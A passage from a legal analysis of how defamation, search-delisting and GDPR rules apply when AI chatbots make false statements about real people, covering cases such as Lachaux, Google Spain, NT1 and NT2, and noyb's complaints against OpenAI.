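No English court seems to have decided a defamation claim over a model's answer, so the outcome would depend on general rules. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that claimants must prove this harm from the statement's actual or probable effect, and that grave wording alone is not enough. A model's statement that Venn had a fraud conviction might not meet this test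 if the only reader was a homeowner, but it might if the only reader was about to hire Venn as finance director.

A company that trades for profit must also show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. This requirement would stop many corporate complaints. Tarnbeck would need something like Wolf River's evidence of cancelled contracts, and a single lost sale of solar panels would probably not be enough.

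A claimant who gets past this hurdle is in a stronger position than in the United States. English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false, so the defendant has to prove that it is substantially true. The claimant also does not have to prove negligence, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution could still lose unless it had a defence.

The most relevant defence is innocent dissemination, from section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996. It protects a defendant that was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe that it was helping to publish something defamatory. The Act defines the author as the person from whom the statement originates, and if the model invented Venn's conviction, it is hard to name an author other than the developer. The developer could reply that it only runs a system through which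 people retrieve information, which the Act treats more leniently. It could also cite the 2009 ruling that Google did not publish its snippets. This reply is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page but weak when it makes something up. The defence matters mostly for harm done before anyone complains, because a convincing letter from Venn would give the developer reason to believe that the statement was defamatory.

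Britain has kept its own version of the hosting exemption, which also covers only information that a user provides.

Parliament did not foresee how the defence of honest opinion would apply to chatbots. The statement must indicate the basis of the opinion, and an honest person must have been able to hold that opinion on the facts that existed. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. Nobody at the developer has any view of Tarnbeck's service, so a strict reading could make the defence unavailable for chatbots' opinions. The defence for publications in the public interest is hard to apply for a similar reason, because it depends on what the defendant reasonably believed about a statement that no employee had seen.

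### Australia, Canada and Ireland

Brian Hood's complaint was the first prominent test of these rules outside the United States. Hood had been the whistleblower in a scandal over bribes that won banknote printing contracts abroad for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. ChatGPT described him as having been imprisoned over the scandal, although he had never been charged. In March 2023 his lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal letter that Australian law requires before a defamation suit. The company had 28 days to respond.

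By early 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT no longer made the claim, and Hood dropped the matter without suing, partly because of the cost of going to court. He got the correction he mainly wanted, but no judge decided whether OpenAI had published the statement or how a claimant could prove how many people had read it. That proof would have been important because since 2021 most of Australia has required defamation claimants to show serious harm.

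Companies have less protection under Australian law than under English law. A business with ten or more employees generally cannot sue for defamation, so Tarnbeck might have to leave the matter to Venn or sue for injurious falsehood, the equivalent of trade libel, which requires proof of malice and financial loss. In 2024 several jurisdictions, including New South Wales, exempted search engines from liability for automated results. The exemption covers results made up of titles, links, extracts and images, so it probably doesn't cover a paragraph written by a model.

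Canada's best-known dispute concerns Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddle player from Nova Scotia. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after a Google AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender, apparently mixing him up with another man of the same surname. The First Nation apologised, and Google changed the text. No Canadian court appears to have ruled on Google's liability, but the facts would support a strong claim. In *Grant v Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a plaintiff at common law must prove that the words were defamatory, that they referred to the plaintiff, and that at least one other person received them. The court then presumes falsity and damage. MacIsaac could point to readers who believed the overview and acted on it. Quebec follows civil law and, unlike the common-law provinces, requires fault.

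The closest Irish case concerns a story from BNN Breaking, a news site that used AI to rewrite other publishers' articles. In 2023 Microsoft's news portal MSN carried the story, which reported that an Irish broadcaster was facing trial for alleged sexual misconduct. It was illustrated with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a broadcaster who had no connection to the case. Fanning sued Microsoft and BNN Breaking in Ireland, and there seems to have been no judgment on liability. Microsoft can at least argue that an outside publisher wrote the article and chose the picture, an argument Google could not make about MacIsaac.

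### What a claimant can obtain

Courts differ as much in what they can order as in what they require a claimant to prove.

| Place | Fault | Order to stop | Money | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | None for an order to stop, but required for damages | The usual remedy, available within weeks | Proven loss, and compensation to individuals for serious violations | A court can order the retraction of a false fact |
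| England and Wales | None, unless innocent dissemination applies | Normally only after trial | The main remedy | A court can order a summary of its judgment |
| Australia | None, subject to a similar defence | Normally only after trial | Capped for non-financial harm | Usually part of a settlement offer |
| Ireland | None, subject to a similar defence | Possible, but rare before trial | The main remedy | A court can order a correction |
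| Canada outside Quebec | None, subject to a similar defence | Normally only after trial | The main remedy, with damage presumed | Usually voluntary |
| United States | At least negligence, or actual malice for public figures | Rare | The main remedy | Usually voluntary |

Someone who only wants a false answer to stop is best off in Germany. The professor in Aachen got an order less than four weeks after hearing about the problem, and he did not have to show that Google had been careless or that the answer had caused him any loss. Someone who has lost business and wants compensation may do better in a common law country, but must be able to pay for a long case. In England, they would also have to prove serious harm, which German law does not require.

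The burden of proving truth is likely to influence developers most. American plaintiffs usually have to prove that a statement about a matter of public concern is false. In the other countries, once a statement is damaging enough, the defendant generally has to prove it true. A developer could easily prove Tarnbeck's fine, because the regulator's decision is on record. But it may be unable to prove a true claim that rests on customers' experiences or a local newspaper report, even if its model repeated the claim accurately, and will find it cheaper to delete the claim.

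## How courts and search engines decide delisting requests

Delisting removes a link from the results of a search for a person's name while the page itself stays online. People in the European Union have had a right to it, under certain conditions, since 2014. Someone who can't sue over an article because it is true may still be able to make it harder to find this way. Chatbot developers also have to decide when accurate information about people should stop coming up in response to their names, and the decisions on delisting requests are the largest body of experience with that problem.

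### Google Spain and its test

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices about an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*, he asked the newspaper to stop showing the information, without success. Spain's data protection authority took no action against the newspaper but ordered Google to remove the links, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

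In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine has its own duties under data protection law, separate from the publisher's. Google had argued that delisting requests belonged with the publisher, who had put the information online and could judge whether it was lawful. The judges reasoned that a search for a name gives anyone a "structured overview" of what the web contains about that person, letting the searcher build a profile from facts that would otherwise have stayed scattered. They thought this could intrude on someone's privacy more than the original page did.

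This reasoning also explains why a lawful page can stay online after a search engine removes its link. A newspaper may benefit from exceptions for journalism that don't appear to cover a search engine, and the two use the information for different purposes. People can go to the search engine without approaching the publisher first, because websites copy each other and some publishers are outside the reach of EU law. Delisting affects only searches for the person's name, so anyone who searches for the auction rather than for Costeja can still find the notices.

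A search engine must remove a link if the information behind it is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant, or excessive in view of its purpose and the time that has passed. The person doesn't have to show that the link caused harm. "As a rule", privacy outweighs both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name, unless there is a particular reason to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life. The notices about Costeja were sensitive and 16 years old, and the judges saw no special public interest in them but left the final decision to the Spanish court.

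That default is the weakest part of the judgment. The judges treated privacy as a fundamental right but the searcher's access to information as only an interest. The CJEU corrected this in 2019 in *GC and Others* (C-136/17) by expressly weighing freedom of information, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects.

### How the factors work in practice

European data protection authorities published 13 criteria in November 2014, and judges and search engines still use much the same ones. They ask what role the person plays in public life, how old the information is, how sensitive it is, whether it is accurate, and what use the public has for it now.

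*GC and Others* dealt mainly with sensitive personal data. Four people had asked Google to delist pages about them: a satirical video about a local politician's alleged affair, an article naming a former press officer of the Church of Scientology, reports of a criminal investigation that ended without a trial, and reports of a conviction for sexually assaulting children. EU law generally bans processing data about matters such as sex life and religion, and restricts data about crimes. The CJEU held that these rules bind search engines too, but only once someone makes a request. The search engine may then keep a link to especially sensitive data only if the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

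The judges added that even if a search engine may keep a link to an old report of criminal proceedings, such as an arrest, it must order the results so that they give an accurate overall picture of the current legal position. Pages reporting an acquittal, for example, should come first.

The English High Court's 2018 decision in *NT1 and NT2 v Google* showed how much can depend on a claimant's later conduct. Mr Justice Warby considered claims by two anonymised businessmen with old criminal convictions. Both convictions were spent, meaning enough time had passed for English law to treat the men as rehabilitated for most purposes. Warby held that this counted heavily in favour of delisting but did not decide the matter by itself.

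NT1 had received four years in prison in the late 1990s for conspiracy to account falsely. He had denied the charge at trial and still showed no remorse, and the judge found that he had misled the public and the court. He was also still in business, and the judge rejected his delisting claim because people thinking of dealing with him had a reason to know about his past dishonesty.

NT2 had been sentenced to six months in prison in the early 2000s for conspiring to intercept communications, after hiring investigators to find out who was targeting his company. He had pleaded guilty and shown genuine remorse. His new business was in a different field, and Warby saw little risk that he would offend again. Warby ordered Google to delist the links but awarded NT2 no damages because Google had taken reasonable care.

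If Orla Venn had a 20-year-old fraud conviction, the result would probably depend on the same facts. She would look more like NT1 if she were a director still taking deposits from homeowners, and more like NT2 if she had left business altogether. The conviction would be real either way, so a developer couldn't settle such a request just by checking the court record.

Courts sometimes order publishers to change the original page too. *Hurbain v Belgium* concerned a 1994 article in the newspaper Le Soir about a drunk driver who had killed two people. The driver, a doctor, had served the sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation by the time the newspaper put its archive online in 2008. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace the doctor's name with an X online. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held, by 12 votes to five, that the order did not violate the publisher's freedom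 of expression.

The Strasbourg judges considered the information's nature and age, whether it still mattered, how well known the person was and how they had since behaved, the harm from keeping it online, how easily people could reach it, and the order's effect on press freedom. They noted that the paper archive remained intact. The five dissenters had reason to worry, because editing an archive affects every reader, not only those who search for a name. Delisting is milder, which is a good reason to consider it first.

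### What a requester must prove about accuracy

Costeja never disputed that the auction notices were true. In *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20), decided in December 2022, the CJEU addressed how much proof a search engine should demand when someone does allege that a page is false.

Two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles criticising the group's business model and thumbnail photographs showing the managers with a luxury car and in aircraft. They said the articles were false. Other publications had accused the website that published the articles of attacking companies and then offering to delete the attacks for money. The Star's *Google must remove 'manifestly inaccurate' data, EU top court says* (2022) reports that Google refused because it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

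The CJEU put a fairly light burden of proof on the requester. According to its press release, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), the requester must prove that the information is "manifestly inaccurate", but needs to supply only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find and doesn't need a court decision against the publisher. The inaccurate part must also matter to the page as a whole, so a wrong middle name would not be enough.

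If that evidence makes the error obvious, the search engine must remove the link. If it doesn't, the search engine may refuse, and the person can go to a regulator or a court. The search engine does not have to investigate the facts or debate them with the publisher. But if it learns that the person has started legal proceedings over the disputed information, it must warn users about the proceedings. An adviser to the court, Advocate General Pitruzzella, had wanted search engines to do more, including contacting the publisher where possible when a complaint was credible but inconclusive. The judges decided that this would burden search engines too heavily and encourage them to remove links just to avoid the work.

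When the managers' case returned to Germany, the BGH held in May 2023 that Google did not have to delist the articles, because the managers had not given it the necessary proof. Google did have to remove the thumbnails, because the pictures served little purpose in the search results without the articles to explain them.

The rule can be hard on someone falsely accused of something that leaves no records. Venn could disprove an alleged conviction with a court certificate, but a person falsely accused of bullying employees has no equivalent document. Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022), on a blog by English barristers, expresses doubt that the judgment will make the courts' approach much more predictable, and suggests that uncertainty about the outcome is a major reason few of these disputes reach British courts.

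### How far a delisting reaches

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove delisted links from searches worldwide. Google appealed, and in *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17), decided in September 2019, the CJEU held that EU law requires a search engine to delist links on its versions for all EU countries, but not worldwide. Other countries balance privacy and access to information differently, and some have no right to delisting. The search engine must prevent people in the EU from getting around the delisting by switching to a foreign version, or at least seriously discourage it. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

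The judgment also held that EU law does not prohibit a national authority from requiring worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved. In practice, Google removes the link from its European results and uses location signals to block it in the requester's country, whichever version of the site the searcher uses, so a customer in New York can still find it.

### Who decides, and how often they agree to remove a link

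Judges issued these rulings, but Google staff make nearly all delisting decisions. *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a study of delisting requests to the company, calls this a critical feature of the 2014 judgment because a private company must decide when privacy outweighs the public's access to lawful information.

According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, part of its transparency report, the company had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 links by 16 February 2025. It had delisted 51.3% of the 5.9 million links it had decided on. The links it had not yet decided on were awaiting review or more information.

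Google has been removing a larger share of the links it reviews. *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten*, later updated to cover five years, gives a removal rate of 45% for about 3.2 million links up to May 2019. The overall rate has since reached 51.3%, so Google must have removed nearly 60% of the links it reviewed after that. Google's staff may have become more willing to approve requests, or people may have learned which requests work.

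The newspaper article *Polacy chcą usuwać swoje dane z Google. Tylu wniosków jeszcze nie było* (Tokarz, 2026) reports nearly 250,000 requests across Europe for more than 700,000 links, apparently between January and the autumn of 2026. In all of 2024 there were about 177,000 requests for 814,000 links, so the number of requests has grown but the average request covers fewer links. *Rafał Brzoska pokazał Polakom, że mają swoje prawa. Zaczynają je egzekwować* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) connects the increase in Poland with a businessman's campaign against online scams. The success rate there rose from just under 50% to over 60% in September, but the figures don't show how much of that rise came from changes in Google's decisions and how much from changes in the requests.

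Private individuals have made 90.7% of the requests since 2016, and politicians and government officials under 2%. But 1% of requesters account for about a fifth of the links. In 2018 Search Engine Land reported that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, were behind 14.6% of requests and 20.8% of delistings. Hiring help is not improper, but these figures suggest that people who can pay use the right more effectively.

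People submit delisting requests to Google through a web form, and Google says that a person reviews each one. Google then emails the requester its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses. Common reasons for refusing include that the page relates to the requester's professional life, a past crime or political office, or that it is journalism or a government document. Anyone who disagrees can complain to a regulator or sue.

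Anonymised examples show how Google applies the factors. It delisted 12 links about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings over banned nationalist lyrics on a party invitation, because the person was a student at the time and not politically active, and the proceedings had ended without a conviction. It kept all 11 links that a Bulgarian politician complained about. Some of them mentioned the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had already disclosed in a book.

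Google chose these examples, so outsiders can't use them to check whether it treats similar people alike. Eighty academics had asked Google to release more data about what it delists and who asks. Google also deleted automated spam requests from its totals in 2017, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*.

In October 2026 a Milan court found Google's procedure for handling delisting requests inadequate, in a case brought by members of Algopolio, a digital rights association. The judges objected to overly standardised, automated replies, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Google had until 15 November to let people attach documents and to give them understandable reasons specific to their case, with a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay (D'Enrico, 2026, *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve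 cambiare procedura*).

Google announced an appeal and told Sky TG24 that dedicated teams examine every case meticulously. Those teams could study a request carefully and still send a stock reply. But after *TU and RE*, requesters must be able to upload documents, because they can hardly prove that a page is manifestly false through a form that doesn't accept evidence.

### Forged court orders, false copyright notices and Eliminalia

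Some people get links removed by fraud, and reputation management firms have done this for clients. They often use court orders or copyright notices instead of the delisting form, because these can work worldwide and don't require anyone to weigh the public interest.

Google often removes links in response to a court order that finds a page defamatory, even if the order binds only the page's author. This practice created a market for fake orders. In 2019, CBS News and Eugene Volokh reported finding more than 60 fraudulent court orders sent to Google. Michael Arnstein, who ran a New York sapphire business, had won a genuine order over bad reviews, then used it as a template and forged a judge's signature to get more links removed. He was sentenced to nine months in prison in 2018.

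Other schemes obtained orders from real judges. In 2016 Volokh and Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, described about 25 suspicious lawsuits in which a supposed author quickly admitted to libel. In many of the cases, Volokh and Levy could find no sign that the defendant existed. The judge signed the order because the two parties appeared to agree, so checking with the court would only have confirmed that the order was authentic.

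A false copyright notice can get a news article removed from search results without a court order. The fraudster copies an unflattering article onto a new website, gives the copy an earlier date, and accuses the newspaper of stealing it. Search engines have an incentive to act on such notices quickly because doing so protects them from liability under American law. In 2022, Lumen, a Harvard-based archive of removal requests, described almost 34,000 notices that appeared to use this method. In 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google restored more than 52,000 links after the Journal showed it evidence of fake claims.

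This fraud is easy to miss because copyright reports to Google list more links than anyone can read. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* puts the total at over 21 billion links by December 2026.

The most detailed evidence about a single firm comes from a leak of some 50,000 internal documents from Eliminalia, a Spanish company. Forbidden Stories, a group that continues the work of threatened journalists, published its investigation with partner newspapers in February 2023. The files listed about 1,500 clients from 2015 to 2021, including people convicted of or investigated for serious crimes. Eliminalia sent false copyright complaints. It also sent legal threats that cited EU data protection law, using addresses that resembled those of an EU office. Qurium, a Swedish organisation that protects news sites from digital attacks, traced a network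 of some 600 fake news websites to the firm. These sites carried harmless articles about Eliminalia's clients, which pushed critical reports down the search results.

These numbers count only the fraud that investigators caught, so they don't measure how common it is. They do show that official-looking documents are not enough on their own. If Venn's lawyers send a certificate showing no conviction, the developer should confirm it with the court that supposedly issued it. For a court order, staff should also check whether anyone defended the case.

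Outsiders uncovered much of this fraud because Google sends copies of many removal requests to Lumen. Similar fraud would be much harder to detect if a chatbot developer kept every complaint private. Developers should at least publish how many complaints they receive, who sends them, and what they change in response.

### Applying the test to a model's answer

The reasoning behind *Google Spain* applies well to a chatbot. If a list of links is a structured overview of a person, a paragraph that combines the linked pages is an even more structured one, and the reader doesn't have to open any of them. The factors also apply. Like Warby, a developer can ask how long ago Venn's hypothetical conviction was, whether Venn has changed, and whether homeowners still need to know about it.

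The delisting cases assume a stranger who types in a name for unknown reasons, but a question to a chatbot often shows why the user is asking. A chatbot could therefore leave the old conviction out of an answer to "Who is Orla Venn?" and include it when a homeowner asks whether to trust this director with a deposit. No court has approved that distinction for chatbots, but it follows the reasoning in the English case, in which NT1 lost mainly because his conviction was still relevant to people who might do business with him.

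Two smaller rules from the CJEU suit generated text better than search results. A search engine can only move the report of an acquittal to the top and hope that people read it, whereas a chatbot can put the arrest and the acquittal in one sentence. It can also add that the person disputes an allegation in court, so there is less need to leave the allegation out.

The rule on proof works poorly for claims that a model invents, because the developer can check them without hearing from any publisher, as the Munich judges pointed out about AI Overviews. It would be unfair to make Venn prove that a conviction is manifestly false before anyone at the developer looks for evidence of it. The *TU and RE* standard makes more sense when a chatbot accurately reports and attributes a newspaper's allegation.

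Delisting is the hardest part of this approach to apply to language models, because an answer has no single link to remove. The closest equivalent is to exclude a page from retrieval when someone asks about Venn by name, while leaving it available for questions about the solar industry. But the model may find the same fact on another page or produce it from its weights, and whether data protection law can require changes to the weights is a separate question. A developer can filter answers for users in Europe, but it normally runs the same weights everywhere, so changing them would also affect users in New York.

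Delisting also leaves readers a way to find what is missing. Someone who suspects that a search for Venn is incomplete can search for the court case instead, and Google shows a general notice under many name searches in Europe that it may have removed results. A chatbot's answer looks complete even when it leaves something out, so a developer that adopted the delisting factors without a similar safeguard would hide more than a search engine does. The developer should tell users when it is withholding information for legal reasons, without hinting at what it is.

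As a company, Tarnbeck can't ask for the delisting of an article about its fine. Venn could ask Google to remove the article from searches for "Orla Venn", but would probably fail, since the fine is recent and concerns a business that Venn still runs. Even if Venn succeeded, people who searched for "Tarnbeck Solar" would still find the article. If a chatbot developer removed the fine from answers about the company at Venn's request, Tarnbeck would get more protection than European law gives it against a search engine.

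## Data protection demands to correct or erase what a model says

As well as allowing delisting, European data protection law gives people rights against false claims. In some ways these rights are easier to use than a defamation suit. Orla Venn wouldn't have to show that anyone else had read the answer about a fraud conviction, that it had damaged Venn's reputation, or that the developer had been careless. The rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in a similar form after leaving the EU.

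### Who can make a demand, and who has to answer it

The GDPR protects personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), organisations must keep this data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must also take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for.

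Article 16 gives Venn the right to have inaccurate data corrected, known as the right of rectification. Article 17 adds a right of erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as that an organisation no longer needs the data or had no lawful reason to process it. Venn can also ask what data the developer holds and where it came from. The developer normally has a month to respond, and a regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

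Tarnbeck has none of these rights, because only a "natural person", meaning a living human being, holds them. Data protection law developed largely to protect private life, and companies have other ways to defend their reputations. The CJEU held in 2010 that a company can rely on the EU's fundamental right to data protection only if its official name identifies a person. A claim about "Orla Venn Solar" might therefore also be personal data about Venn. So might a sentence naming Venn as the director of a company that a regulator has fined.

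Requests go to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a public chatbot this is normally the developer. If a bank puts another company's model on its website, the bank will usually be a controller for its chatbot's answers, though it can't retrain the model. The hosting exemption is unlikely to help either the bank or the developer. In December 2025, in a case about a false advertisement that a user had posted, the CJEU held that an online marketplace could not use this exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

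### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, test these rights against ChatGPT. The first, from April 2024, is about a public figure's date of birth. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes how the chatbot repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of saying it didn't know. Fortune (2024) identifies the public figure as Schrems.

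Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that this would also block all other information about him. He also asked for a copy of his data, and noyb complains that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what data it had processed or where the data came from. The group asked the Austrian regulator to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

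OpenAI had already used a filter in another case. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, found in 2023 that ChatGPT was describing him as dead, and asked OpenAI to erase his data from the model. According to Binns and Edwards, OpenAI apparently responded by stopping ChatGPT from answering prompts that mentioned him. Hanff considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely, which it does not seem to have done.

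The second noyb complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The complaint, which noyb (2025) filed with Norway's regulator on 20 March 2025, reproduces the answer, which described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. No one had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he did have three sons and come from Trondheim, the town in the story, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real one. These details made it hard to argue that the story was about nobody in particular.

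Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received what the complaint calls a "template-answer". noyb then asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, to restrict the processing of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. OpenAI said publicly that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had since gained web search. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began looking people up, but objects that the false data may still be in the model.

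Neither complaint has produced a decision. noyb's log of the birthday case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and that the case reached a complaints unit in Ireland in January 2025. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in autumn 2026. Holmen's complaint has also moved to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

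The group had tried to prevent this by arguing in Holmen's complaint that people in the United States made the decisions about the model, and that OpenAI's Dublin office, which had 22 employees listed on LinkedIn, mostly sold products. If so, the Norwegian regulator could have handled the case itself.

### The Italian fine and the move to Ireland

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted much sooner. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. Its reasons included false information about people and a data breach ten days earlier. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered OpenAI to make changes.

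On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to PPC Land, the Garante found that OpenAI had not reported a data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training, had poor privacy notices, lacked age checks, and had failed to carry out an earlier campaign. None of these violations concerned false statements about people, so the fine would have been weak precedent for Venn even if it had been upheld.

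A Rome court suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. In the full reasoning, published in May, Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, presents it much more broadly, as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision.

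The reason was the GDPR's one-stop shop, which gives the lead on a company's processing across Europe to the regulator in the country where the company has its main European establishment. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante issued its fine. Colla held that a case without a final decision must move to the new lead regulator, even if the alleged violations happened earlier.

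Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, now has to deal with ChatGPT's false claims about people. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. The report has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. It deals with companies' plans, not individual complaints, so it is a poor guide to how Holmen's case will end.

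Binns and Edwards favour data protection partly because an independent regulator can spare people the cost of suing. That helps only if the regulator reaches a decision. Schrems has waited more than two years for a regulator to rule on a birthday, whereas the professor in Aachen got a court order within four weeks. The GDPR also allows people to sue a controller directly, and someone in Venn's position should probably consider it.

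### Whether a probable sentence can be inaccurate

In its terms, as quoted in Holmen's complaint, OpenAI warns that output may not accurately reflect real people because machine learning is probabilistic. A developer could go further and argue that its model holds no record that could be wrong, only a tendency to produce certain words. If the false conviction appears in 4% of answers about Venn, that figure correctly describes the model.

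The trouble with this argument is that the homeowner never sees the 4%. The screen shows only a sentence about a conviction, which court records show is false. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, also rejects the idea that a claim falls outside the law because it was statistically inferred. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it accepts that people may extract "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data" from a model.

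Developers have a better argument, which is that how accurate data must be depends on its purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that an exam candidate's written answers are personal data, but that the candidate can't use the right of rectification to replace wrong answers with right ones. The script exists to show what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record. The UK's regulator applied similar reasoning to generative AI in 2024. It suggested that a model that helps game designers invent storylines need not be accurate about historical figures, but one that summarises customers' complaints must be.

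Whether an invented statement is inaccurate therefore depends on context. If someone asks for a comic story in which Venn robs a bank, the robbery isn't an inaccurate record of anything, though it might still be cruel. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), distinguishes invented outputs that appear factual from those that appear fictional. That distinction seems right, and the answer about Venn's conviction is on the factual side, because the homeowner asked a factual question and the chatbot presented its answer as fact.

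Deciding how much accuracy the law demands is harder, because any fix may occasionally fail. The accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", so a developer that made a serious effort could comply even if an error recurs. The right of rectification has no such qualification, and a strict regulator could treat one recurrence as a failure to correct the data. Binns and Edwards suggest a proportionality test based on the harm, under which a false claim that someone was convicted of murder would justify more expensive work than a wrong birthday.

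### Whether a warning is enough

The noyb complaints also address the small notice under the chat box. Kleanthi Sardeli, one of the group's lawyers, said that "adding a disclaimer that you do not comply with the law" doesn't make the law disappear. In May 2024, the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT also considered such warnings insufficient to satisfy the accuracy principle, though useful because users are likely to take answers about people as fact.

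This is the better view, because a warning about errors does not correct them. A credit agency would not be allowed to keep a false bankruptcy on someone's file just because it printed "may contain errors" on every page. Binns and Edwards call the taskforce's suggested measures "timid", and add that people will be more likely to believe chatbots as the models improve.

A specific qualification can help correct an answer because it changes the claim. "I have no reliable information about a conviction" is accurate if the developer has found none. Adding that a tribunal later cancelled a fine can correct an incomplete answer, and Article 16 expressly lets people have incomplete data completed. But "Venn was convicted of fraud, though I may be mistaken" would be a poor correction because it still presents the conviction as probable.

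### Whether the weights contain personal data

OpenAI offered Schrems a filter, but he wanted the date corrected. Who is right depends partly on whether the model contains personal data when nobody is using it.

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model does not store personal data. Software cuts text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then produces numbers that describe how such fragments tend to go together. The fragments appear in many unrelated words. The CJEU has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the commissioner reasoned that each of those is linked to a particular person or that person's property, while a fragment or a number in a model is not.

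Researchers have extracted people's details from models. The commissioner answered this objection by saying that a plausible detail might match the training data by coincidence, and that ruling this out takes expertise, money and access to that data. Under the law, someone is identifiable only if they can be identified by lawful methods that don't need disproportionate effort. Denmark's regulator had reached the same conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

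Binns and Edwards consider these arguments misleading and partly wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treat "Müller" as a single token. More importantly, a model represents a token differently depending on the words around it, so "Müller" can refer to one footballer after "Thomas" and another after "Gerd". Converting text into numbers doesn't remove the information about people, since every computer file consists of numbers. The words "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often come before "Obama", which is both a pattern in language and a fact about Obama. Researchers have located individual facts in particular parts of a model and edited them.

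Encrypted files remain personal data for anyone who has the key. The commissioner anticipated that models would be compared to such files and objected that no key can restore a model's whole training set. That is true, but Venn is worried about one sentence, and a homeowner may be able to produce it without attacking the model, just by asking "Who is Orla Venn?"

Binns and Edwards concede that a model might write "Mia Müller has lied" only because it associates each of those names with lying in general. If it learned nothing about a real Mia Müller, the sentence may not be about anyone. The model's claim that Venn was convicted could arise in a similar way. But once the prompt gives Venn's name, employer and town, the answer clearly concerns Venn. The developer then has to deal with an incorrect output, even though the model may not contain a stored falsehood that could be erased.

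The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In December 2024 the board answered that it depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract data about the people in its training set, and an insignificant risk that ordinary queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and the developer must document why its model counts as anonymous.

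A model that sorts invoices might well pass this test. General chatbots are much less likely to, because they give correct biographies of famous people on request. The board also wrote that a model can't be anonymous if it was designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. Developers will deny that they designed their chatbots for this, though many people use them that way.

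The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a similar position. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies someone and asks how likely people are to use such a prompt in each application. This approach fits the CJEU's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which held that the same coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people behind it and not for one that can't.

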